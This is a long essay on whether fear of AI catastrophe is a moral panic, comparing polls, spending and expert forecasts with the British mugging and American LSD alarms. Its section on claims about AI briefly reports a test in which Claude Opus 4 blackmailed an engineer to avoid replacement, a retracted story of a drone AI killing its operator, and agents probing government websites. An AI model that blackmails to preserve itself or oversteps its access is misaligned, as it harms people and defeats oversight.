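AI did not dominate the election, though it ought to have if one American adult in six were as sure that it will destroy humanity as that the sun will rise. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, just below gun policy. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey from the second week of October by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, in which 35 per cent named AI among their most important issues, compared with 85 per cent for the economy and 64 per cent for the war with Iran.

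Even fewer voters could have chosen AI when they had to name a single issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, reports that about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

The same public can look panicked or indifferent, depending on whether the pollster asks about a danger alone or alongside the price of groceries. The two results are consistent, because someone can sincerely believe that AI might destroy humanity and still vote on her rent, which is due this month, if she doubts that her congressman can do anything about superintelligence. The figures by party suggest that belief in extinction does not determine how people vote. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats thought that AI would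 almost certainly destroy humanity. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, against 34 per cent of those who backed Republicans.

Rankings depend on which other issues the pollster lists. In a September poll by Emerson College, AI regulation came immediately after immigration and petrol prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, which relays a report by NDTV World. That makes the public look much less indifferent to AI than Pew's list does. Rankings also depend on what else is going wrong, and in 2026 Americans had a war and rising prices to think about. Nor does a low rank show that a danger is small. Climate change came last in a Gallup survey of eleven issues that October, with 29 per cent calling it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns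 ahead of midterm elections*, but few people would conclude from this that climate change is not dangerous.

Some of the strongest reactions to AI in 2026 had little to do with extinction. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported for Gallup that seven in ten Americans opposed building a data centre near them, and 48 per cent strongly opposed it. Neighbours' complaints include noise. In Pew's survey, 61 per cent of voters disliked political leaders who supported such projects locally, and only 8 per cent liked them for it. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, also for Gallup, found that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. An analyst who adds these answers to the fear of catastrophic AI risk and calls the total a panic about superintelligence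 is counting people who may never have thought about superintelligence.

### News coverage and money

Newspaper coverage is a poor measure of public feeling. Prospect remarks that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and other authors published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the year before Coxon resigned. Coverage rose sharply because a resignation gives editors an event to report. The increase need not mean that the danger had grown or that the public was much more afraid. A count of articles also includes those that dismiss the fear, such as Prospect's.

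The world does not look at all panicked about AI when judged by investment. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but data centres account for much of it.

Nobody has an equally solid figure for spending on safety. AI companies do much of the research themselves and do not publish its cost separately. They would also have to decide what to include, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Grants are easier to trace, but announcements often mix purposes and years. In November 2023, ten American foundations said they intended to give more than $200 million to work on AI, but they gave no deadline, and the money was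 meant to address present harms rather than prevent extinction.

A rough comparison is possible despite this uncertainty. Suppose that the world spends $500 million a year on research into catastrophic AI risk. The four companies' investment would then be 1,450 times as large. If the supposed figure is ten times too low, the investment is still 145 times as large, and safety spending would have to exceed $7 billion to reach even 1 per cent of it. Such a ratio does not prove complacency, though campaigners sometimes treat it as proof. Companies build data centres because they expect to profit from them, and the cost of construction does not show how much safety research is worth funding. The ratio does make it hard to argue that fear of catastrophe has taken over the industry's budget.

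### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

Some critics say that concern about extinction is excessive because it takes attention from the harms AI does now. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that if we build regulations around a future fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this argument into steps. The critic has to show that something distracting has happened, such as a surge of hype and investment, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it draws attention away from present harms. The paper raises doubts about each step. Investment, for instance, may have risen because ChatGPT impressed people, and may then have caused the talk of extinction.

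The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the claim about ordinary readers, that warnings of AI catastrophe make them care less about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Their results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025, and the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises them. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others saw headlines about harms it already does, such as misinformation and discrimination, and a third group saw headlines about its benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned the groups were about each kind of danger.

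Headlines about AI catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms. Even after reading the headlines, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

An experiment that finds no decline may have been too small to detect one. If the researchers had divided 10,000 people evenly among three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group would have had about 1,100 people. Any one experiment could then have missed a decline smaller than about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large effect on readers but weaker evidence against a small one.

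The experiments also measured only stated worry. A participant can report more concern about extinction without reporting less about bias, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction, accepting the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not as evidence about funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. Reading a few headlines for an experiment may also have a different effect from reading them for three years.

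Evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 came after public warnings about extinction that spring, but it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers or closely related subjects. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Neither case shows what officials would have done without the warnings about extinction.

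Even proof that the concern diverted attention from other problems would not show that it was excessive. A hospital is right to move nurses from the eye clinic to the emergency ward after a train crash if the crash is as bad as the hospital believes. Similarly, whether legislators would be wrong to spend less time on biased hiring software and more on superintelligence depends on how large each danger is.

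## Testing for disproportion where the harm can be counted

Police forces count robberies and hospitals count poisonings, so readers can ask for the figures when someone calls the reaction to such a harm excessive. If the disproportionality criterion works for any harms, it should work for these. Sociologists have argued at length about two cases, the British alarm about mugging in the early 1970s and the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s. In both cases, the counts showed that some claims were false but did not settle how concerned people should have been.

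### Signs of an excessive reaction

Waddington had complained that students of moral panics had no criteria for deciding when a response is out of proportion. Goode and Ben-Yehuda answered him with four indicators, which Hamilton (2005), in *Moral panic revisited*, adopts in her defence of the concept:

- Inflated figures: people grossly exaggerate the numbers that measure the problem.
- Invented harms: people make figures up and so rouse the public against a threat that does not exist.
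- Neglect of equal or worse hazards: one problem gets far more attention than another that does as much damage or more. The usual example is illegal drugs compared with legal ones.
- A shift in attention without a shift in harm: the threat stays the same, but people pay it much more attention than before.

If attention to a threat changes but the harm doesn't, the level of concern was wrong in at least one period, and it may have been the earlier one. Adults were neglecting and beating children long before the public took much notice. Garland thinks that once this abuse became visible, people would have condemned it and tried to control it even without exaggerated reporting. A shift in attention without a shift in harm can therefore be a sign of either a panic or the discovery of a neglected problem.

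An observer can also look for the clues Goode listed in 2008, which require no figures. They include false atrocity stories, inflamed vocabulary, proposals to suspend constitutional guarantees, citing a rare bad outcome as though it were typical, and failing to look for signs that terrible things are really happening. Goode says only that these clues make a panic possible or likely.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda do not claim that their indicators work everywhere. In a passage Hamilton quotes, they agree with Ungar that nobody can determine the objective threat from some conditions, but they say this is untrue of "many, possibly most, conditions". The threat from street robbery ought to be one of the easier ones to determine.

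### Mugging in Britain

In August 1972 robbers in London killed a man named Hills, and a police officer used an American word to describe it as "a mugging gone wrong". Newspapers covered muggings heavily that autumn. Judges made three years' imprisonment the norm, even for teenagers. In March 1973 a court sentenced one of three youths from Handsworth, in Birmingham, to twenty years' detention and the other two to ten. In a *Daily Mail* poll, 90 per cent of respondents wanted tougher punishments.

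In *Policing the Crisis*, Hall and his colleagues examined the premise behind all this, that violent robbery was rising as never before. They knew that crime figures are poor evidence. Victims don't report every crime, police forces compile their figures differently, and people report an offence more often when it is in the news. They took the numbers at face value anyway, to see whether they supported the alarm. The law had no offence called mugging, so they used the nearest category, robbery or assault with intent to rob, together with the one mugging figure that every newspaper quoted. The table gives their figures, and its last column adds the steady yearly growth that would produce each total.

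| Offence | Period | Total rise | Yearly average in *Policing the Crisis* | Steady yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 1955–65 | 354% | 35.4% | 16% |
| Robberies | 1965–72 | about 98% | 14% | 10% |
| London muggings | 1968–72 | 129% | 32% | 23% |

Hall and his colleagues concluded that the situation was certainly no worse in 1972 than between 1955 and 1965, and arguably a little better. They inferred that the figures alone could not explain the severity of the reaction.

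Waddington (1995), in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, first published in 1986, objects that they confused rates of change with increments of change, and that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. If robberies in 1955 are set at 100, a rise of 354 per cent takes them to 454 in 1965, and a further 98 per cent takes them to about 900 in 1972. They grew by about 35 a year before 1965 and by about 64 a year after it. The percentage fell only because robberies had become much more common, so each percentage point stood for more victims.

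The disproportionality criterion itself favours Waddington here. Under this criterion, concern should match the size of the threat, *T*, which depends on how many people robbers attack and how badly they hurt them, not on whether the yearly percentage increase is rising or falling. If the public's concern was proportionate in 1965, it should have roughly doubled by 1972.

The averages in *Policing the Crisis* are also wrong because Hall and his colleagues divided each total rise by the number of years, which ignores compounding. Their figure of 35.4 per cent a year for robberies would mean a more than twentyfold increase in ten years, but robberies rose to only four and a half times their original number. They therefore said that London muggings had grown more slowly than robberies had in the decade from 1955, when at steady yearly rates muggings grew faster, by 23 per cent a year against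 16.

Their starting year also helped their case. Crime had fallen in the years up to 1954, so counting from 1955 meant starting from a low base, which made the rise over the next ten years look steep. They acknowledged that McDonald had found a much smaller increase by measuring from 1948 to 1968, but replied that they were testing the sort of simple figure the press used to justify the reaction. That is fair as a reply to the newspapers, but it doesn't show how dangerous the streets were in 1972.

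*Policing the Crisis* had better evidence for its claim that mugging was not new. In December 1968 four youths kicked a Conservative MP in Hyde Park and took £9 and a gold watch, and nobody called it a mugging. In 1862 and 1863 Londoners were terrified of "garrotters", who robbed people by choking them, and Parliament brought in flogging after the attacks had begun to subside. So the police officer and the newspapers that described a "new strain of crime" in 1972 were wrong to call it new. That error doesn't show that the worry was excessive, because an old crime can still become twice as common. Points complains of lazy claims that a problem "ain't nothing new", and cites Eric Schneider, a historian of youth gangs, who thought such claims took the gangs out of their historical context.

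The 129 per cent figure was doubtful too. The police produced it in 1973, at the height of the alarm, and it measured the rise from 1968, when they had no category of mugging. Hall and his colleagues tried every combination of official categories they could think of and could not reproduce it. They report later police counts, apparently made on the same basis, which end with 1,977 muggings in 1975. Working back from these counts gives about 1,550 muggings in London in 1972 and about 675 in 1968. On these figures, the newspapers could truthfully have reported either that muggings had more than doubled since 1968 or that a Londoner's chance of being mugged in 1972 was about one in five thousand.

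### What a proportionate response would have been

Waddington's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the figures. Hall and his colleagues contrasted the reaction with what "a sober, realistic appraisal" would support, but they gave no criteria for telling a sober appraisal from a panic. Without criteria, Waddington wrote, calling concern a moral panic is "no more than a value judgment". He used racial attacks to explore the difficulty. A sociologist who dismisses alarm about mugging will probably take alarm about racial attacks seriously, and may well be right to. But unless he has said how much alarm a given number of assaults deserves, readers can't tell whether he is applying a rule or following his sympathies.

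Hamilton answers that Waddington treats "moral panic" as a casual label, when applying it properly requires first assessing the objective evidence about the problem. Hamilton says the four indicators then show whether the response is proportionate. This answers only part of the objection. The indicators can show that someone inflated a figure, or that the public treats two equal hazards differently. But Waddington asked for *k*, the amount of reaction that one unit of threat deserves, and the indicators don't supply it.

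Separating the reactions helps a little. Suppose that courts had given every robber the same sentence in 1972 as in 1965. There were about twice as many robberies, so if the police had caught the same share of robbers, the courts would have imposed about twice as many years of imprisonment. Total punishment would have kept pace with the crime without any judge becoming more severe. If judges had also tripled the length of each sentence, the total would have risen about sixfold. Someone who defends the longer sentences therefore needs a reason other than the rise in robberies, such as evidence that robbers had become more violent or that severity deters them.

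Judges did defend the harsh sentences as a deterrent, and two Home Office researchers, Baxter and Nuttall, tested that claim on the Handsworth case. According to *Policing the Crisis*, they compared reported robberies in several police areas and found that the sentence did not have the expected effect in any of them. This is good evidence against twenty-year sentences as a remedy, however many robberies there were. It does not show that the pensioner who had begun to avoid the underground at night was wrong to do so. The figures gave some support to the growing worry about robbery but very little to the harshest sentences.

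Later figures don't settle whether a reaction was disproportionate. Hansard (1973), the record of debates in Parliament, reports the Home Secretary, Robert Carr, saying that the police knew of 3,765 robberies in the first half of that year, down about 12 per cent from 4,262 in apparently the same period of 1972. He welcomed the fall but said that "mugging" had no agreed definition. Hansard (1982) includes a minister's answer that puts recorded robberies in 1981 at about 20,000, some 11,000 more than in 1972. People who feared in 1972 that robbery would become much more common were therefore right, but nobody then had the figures for 1981, and a correct forecast of more robberies does not justify every measure taken against them.

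### LSD in the 1960s

Cornwell and Linders (2002) rejected the concept of moral panic altogether, using the American reaction to LSD as their example. Goode quotes them as saying that disproportionality is "so laden with ontological and methodological difficulties" that it is virtually useless as a guide. Their objection is that concern and harm are different kinds of thing, and no scale measures both. They also argued that the reaction to LSD was proportional to the threat the drug posed. They criticized Cohen's 1972 comparison of moral panics to disasters, arguing that people seldom panic in a real disaster, such as the Beverly Hills Supper Club fire of 1977, and that nobody reacts to a drug as people react to flames.

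Goode easily answers the fire comparison. Cohen had meant it loosely and said that the differences were too obvious to spell out. A drug that spreads over several years can threaten a society without putting anyone in immediate danger. Goode adds that disasters normally have no folk devil, whereas the LSD alarm had several, including dealers, hippies and Timothy Leary, the drug's best-known advocate.

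Goode's main reply is that Cornwell and Linders contradict themselves. If nobody can compare concern with a threat, then nobody can say that concern about LSD was in proportion to the threat. As he reports their position, he is right, and they must give up one of the claims. But they could give up the claim that the reaction was proportional and still hold that nobody can measure proportion, so the contradiction doesn't show that Goode can measure disproportion.

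Cornwell and Linders could also keep a weaker version of the claim about LSD. A person reacts rationally if she responds sensibly to the evidence she has, even if that evidence turns out to be wrong. In March 1967 the journal *Science* published a report by Maimon Cohen and two colleagues that LSD damaged human chromosomes. A mother who read about it that spring and became frightened for her student son was not being hysterical. To defend this weaker claim, Cornwell and Linders would need to show only what people had reason to believe at the time, which doesn't require a common scale for fear and harm.

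Goode argues that people, and above all journalists, had no good reason to believe the 1967 report that LSD damages chromosomes. He calls the report shoddy and says that any responsible reporter could have telephoned an expert and asked about the method. The researchers had added LSD to blood cells in the laboratory and examined one psychiatric patient who had taken the drug many times. In 1971 *Science* published a refutation by Dishotsky and colleagues, who reviewed dozens of studies and concluded that pure LSD in moderate doses does not damage chromosomes in the body. Newspapers gave the refutation far less attention than the original claim. This difference in coverage is Goode's strongest evidence of bias, because the better study was available by then. His evidence about 1967 is weaker, because readers then had a report in a leading journal and no refutation.

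Other claims were worse. Newspapers reported that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind. The story was invented, so it meets one of the indicators of disproportion. In 1966 the chairman of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today" and more dangerous than the war in Vietnam. More than 6,000 American servicemen died in Vietnam that year, and nobody has attributed anything like that number of deaths to LSD. Measured by deaths, his comparison was wrong by a very wide margin, whatever the exact number of LSD deaths.

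Goode also relies on a comparison with alcohol, which is less useful than it looks. He cites alcohol's harm to unborn children, but doctors writing in English didn't describe fetal alcohol syndrome until 1973, so Americans in the 1960s couldn't have weighed it against LSD. The comparison also depends on whether one counts harm per user or in total. Tens of millions of Americans drank, so alcohol did far more harm in total, but that doesn't show which of the two would be more dangerous to a young man offered a dose of LSD.

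Goode rightly complains that editors and reporters never asked what proportion of LSD users went mad or jumped off buildings. He gives no figure himself, although one existed. In 1960 Sidney Cohen, a psychiatrist in Los Angeles, collected reports on about 5,000 people who had taken LSD or mescaline, a similar drug, under supervision. Psychotic reactions lasting more than two days occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the experimental volunteers and nearly two in a thousand of the patients. Students who took unknown doses at parties probably fared worse. Still, a newspaper that quoted these figures would have told its readers about a real but small danger, and any claim that LSD commonly drove people insane would have needed better evidence than anecdotes.

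Goode shows that much of what people said about LSD was false, and that some of them could have known it. He also comes closer than his critics allow to showing that the concern was excessive, because in cases such as the Vietnam comparison the gap between the rhetoric and the harm was so large that a rough estimate of the threat is enough. But nothing in his article shows that a more moderate worry, such as a parent's wish that her son would leave the drug alone, was excessive.

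### When the alarm changes the count

Alarm about a harm can alter the figures that an analyst uses to judge whether the alarm is excessive. Maneri (2018), in *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, edited by Peter Vasterman, describes a case in Rome at the beginning of 2009. Newspapers reported four rapes with growing prominence, and *la Repubblica* alone printed 308 articles about them in three months. Two of the four rapes turned out never to have happened. The reported victims had described attackers with Eastern European accents, and the police searched among Romanians. The authorities cleared informal settlements where Roma families lived, though nothing linked the families to the crimes. The government issued an "anti-rape" decree in February.

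The prime minister himself said that rapes were decreasing but that the clamour obliged him to act. Even so, Maneri is cautious about calling the reaction disproportionate. Estimates suggest that Italian police recorded only about nine per cent of rapes, so a change in victims' willingness to report could hide a change in the number of rapes or create the appearance of one. Suppose that 1,000 rapes occur every year and the police record 90 of them. If an alarm persuades more women to come forward and the police record 120, the official figure rises by a third while the number of rapes stays the same. A newspaper could then cite the rise as evidence that the alarm was justified, even though the alarm caused it.

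The police can also shape the count. Maneri says they may record some crimes more readily when they want to look diligent, and less readily when they want to reassure the public. Hall and his colleagues had suspected something similar in London. Recorded muggings there fell by about a fifth in 1973, the year the authorities declared victory over them, while thefts from the person rose. The researchers had no proof, but they wondered whether officers had begun to classify as pickpocketing what they would have called mugging a year before.

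Polls are subject to the same influence. Maneri found that Italian headlines about security and urban decay were nearly ten times as common in 2007 to 2009 as a decade earlier. Pollsters kept announcing a rise in fear, but only one question had been asked over a long period, whether people thought their own area was at risk of crime, and the answers stayed fairly steady. The share who thought so rose only from 29.2 to 36.9 per cent between 2005 and 2008, and the rise did not last. In 2010 the national statistical office stressed that 28.9 per cent of people felt unsafe when they went out alone after dark, but left the other 71.1 per cent out of its table.

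Maneri concludes that analysts can be misled if they use figures of this kind to judge whether a reaction is reasonable, and that they should study how people produce the figures. That is good advice, but the figures can still be evidence. If an alarm makes victims more willing to report a crime but recorded cases still fall, the crime has probably fallen by more than the records show, unless the police have changed how they record it. Analysts can also use counts that the alarm is less likely to affect. Murder figures are better than theft figures because few bodies go unrecorded, and surveys that ask people whether they have been victims include crimes that nobody reported to the police.

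Checking can also change a sceptic's mind. Philip Jenkins had spent ten years showing that various menaces were "vastly overblown", so he had some reason to expect another false alarm when he studied child pornography on the internet, but what he found there persuaded him otherwise. An analyst who had applied Goode's clues to newspapers alone could easily have concluded that the alarm was false.

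### What a false claim proves

A claim that fails a check is false, and people should stop relying on it. Anyone who avoided LSD only because of the chromosome report had no reason to keep avoiding it by the end of 1971. But one false claim is weak evidence about whether the threat is real, since campaigners, reporters and officials exaggerate real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

To show that people can greatly fear a threat that does not exist, Hamilton writes that Renaissance Europe executed about 500,000 people as witches. Historians now estimate that the number was between 40,000 and 60,000. Her figure is about ten times too high, which meets the indicator for inflated figures, but this error does not show that the witch hunts were harmless or that historians make too much of them.

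A false claim about a threat is evidence that the threat is small only to the extent that people exaggerate small threats more often than large ones. Suppose that false claims accompany nine in ten alarms about small threats and eight in ten alarms about large ones. If someone thinks a threat is equally likely to be small or large, and then learns that a claim about it is false, her probability that it is small should rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If false claims were nine times as common in alarms about small threats as in alarms about large ones, it should rise to 90 per cent. Nobody has measured these frequencies, and a person who treats one false story as proof of a panic is assuming that they differ greatly.

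### Claims about AI

In the spring of 2023 the US Air Force colonel in charge of AI testing told a London conference that, in a simulated test, an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying targets. The story was reported around the world. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. This was a false atrocity story of the kind that Goode describes. But the worry it illustrated, that a machine might remove whatever stands between it and its goal, did not depend on the story being true. In 2026 OpenAI paused training after its agents probed government websites, which is much less serious than killing an operator but did happen.

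A second alarm came from treating the result of a contrived test as the model's general behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant in an invented company, had often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, including in 84 per cent of trials in one version of the test. Headlines announced that the system resorts to blackmail when told it will be removed. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and said that with more options the model preferred to send pleas to the people in charge. The test shows that the model could resort to blackmail under pressure, but doesn't measure how often it does so in real offices.

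Claims about electricity are easier to check. In September 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, reported that writing a 100-word email with a chatbot took about 140 watt-hours, enough to run fourteen LED bulbs for an hour. In February 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a typical question to ChatGPT took about 0.3 watt-hours, less than a four-hundredth as much. The second estimate was for a newer, more efficient model, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. A person who gave up chatbots because of the email figure probably saved very little power. But the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres as a whole used 4.4 per cent of America's electricity in 2023, up from 1.9 per cent in 2018, so the small amount of power an email takes does not show that a town is wrong to worry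 about a new data centre.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda designed their indicators to catch people who exaggerate. Holding reassuring writers to the same test means looking for figures that are too low and safeguards that do not exist. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with others, cited such a safeguard in a November 2023 letter to President Biden defending open-source AI. They mentioned the complaint that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow, and said that recent advances had "resolved this issue". In fact, researchers that autumn could explain only some of what went on inside very small models, and in 2025 Dario Amodei, whose company builds some of the largest, was still writing that nobody understood how they work.

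In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of fears about AI, made a testable prediction. He said that everyone knows an object on a table moves when you push the table, but that a system trained only on text would never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". Little more than a year later, GPT-4 answered such questions correctly. People who had felt safe because language models could not learn such things lost that reason. But this ability does not make a model dangerous, and the failed prediction did not affect LeCun's other arguments.

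Hoes and Gilardi also found little support in their experiments for the claim that warnings of extinction make readers care less about present harms. As with the drone, correcting the error removes one argument but does not change the size of the threat.

The indicators that compare reactions are less helpful with AI. When people complain that data centres use too much water, for example, the comparison with other users depends on which water is counted. According to the Berkeley laboratory, American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023. The country's golf courses use roughly 2 trillion litres a year, about thirty times as much, and few people campaign against them. Counting only direct use, golf looks like a worse hazard that is being neglected. But the laboratory also estimated that the power stations supplying the data centres consumed about 800 billion litres,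 and including that water brings the ratio down to between two and three. National totals are also of little use to people in a dry county, who care about what one building takes from their own wells.

To show that attention changed while harm did not, an analyst needs a record of the harm over time. Electricity records show that demand from data centres was rising while people became more worried about it, so this indicator gives no sign of panic. Police forces have only begun to keep records of fraud with faked voices and images, and the figures will rise partly because officers have learned to ask about AI. There is no such record for human extinction, so although coverage rose steeply in September 2026, nobody can check whether the danger stayed flat.

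## Estimating a threat that has no record

Insurers can estimate how many houses will burn down next year because they have records of past fires. Advanced AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no similar record, and any number put on the risk of one is a judgement. Researchers have collected thousands of these judgements since 2016. Worried people and their critics both quote them, often as if they were measurements.

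### What researchers and forecasters have said

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the results of the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10 per cent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers.

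Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Hanania, reports that a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Headlines usually shorten the question to extinction, but it also covers a future in which humanity survives under the permanent control of machines.

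The median was 5 per cent in the 2023 round, so it doubled in about a year. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a small share of respondents change their minds. The mean is therefore a better guide to how far opinion moved.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make predictions more accurate. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, begun in 2025, includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10 per cent of the people alive within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answer depended on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow and AI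 is only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Each figure assumes one speed of progress, so none is the experts' overall estimate. A forecaster who accepted both figures for 2100, thought the two speeds equally likely and ruled out any speed in between would put the chance at 6 per cent.

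The institute had asked about the same scale of death in a 2022 tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers spent months making and defending forecasts. It also asked about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
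| 2022 tournament | AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | The same, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
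| AI Impacts, 2024 round | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |

Other experts gave probabilities for much smaller harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 85 per cent or more. The institute's panel, however, gave at most one chance in four that a single AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. The Delphi experts may have counted losses that build up over time, or may have thought that the catastrophes would mostly happen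 together. They may also not have considered the combined probability that their answers imply.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, synthesizes existing research, so it does not add another poll to these. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its contributors or any government.

A figure of 10 per cent can therefore refer to different things. For the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed, it is the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time. For the institute's experts, it is the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity this century if progress is rapid. The Delphi experts used it for harms that might kill nobody. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, meant the death of everyone within ten years. Because these estimates answer four different questions, it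 would be wrong to report that experts "agree on 10 per cent".

### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

Participants in the 2022 tournament could win prizes for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The institute then ran a smaller study, which it published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and answering questions. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median barely moved from about 0.1 per cent.

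The sceptics and the worried group both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their median estimates of the chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. They disagreed mainly about the next few decades. The sceptics thought that killing everyone is very hard, that change would be slow enough for people to respond, and that a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs strong proof.

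In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, and others doubted this. So the dispute about the size of the threat is partly about how well people will react to warnings.

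A low forecast may not show that a reaction is excessive, because the forecast may already assume that reaction. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay points out that some optimistic forecasters are probably assuming that governments will restrict the technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent without new laws and 1 per cent with them, and expects the laws to pass. She reports 1 per cent. A critic who quotes her figure to show that the laws are unnecessary has misunderstood it, because she would have reported 10 per cent if she had expected the laws to fail.

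### What such numbers cannot do

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey may have been biased towards alarm. In the 2024 round, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10 per cent or more, but nine in ten of the people invited did not reply. If none of the non-respondents held that view, the proportion among everyone invited would be about 5 per cent, and if all of them did, about 95 per cent. The replies alone cannot narrow this range, so the case for the 51 per cent figure depends on what else is known about the researchers who did not reply.

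AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good evidence that campaigners did not produce the survey's result by answering in large numbers. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people had a median answer of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group. But some of them could not remember ever having thought about the subject, so their answers are probably unbiased guesses rather than conclusions, which weakens the figure.

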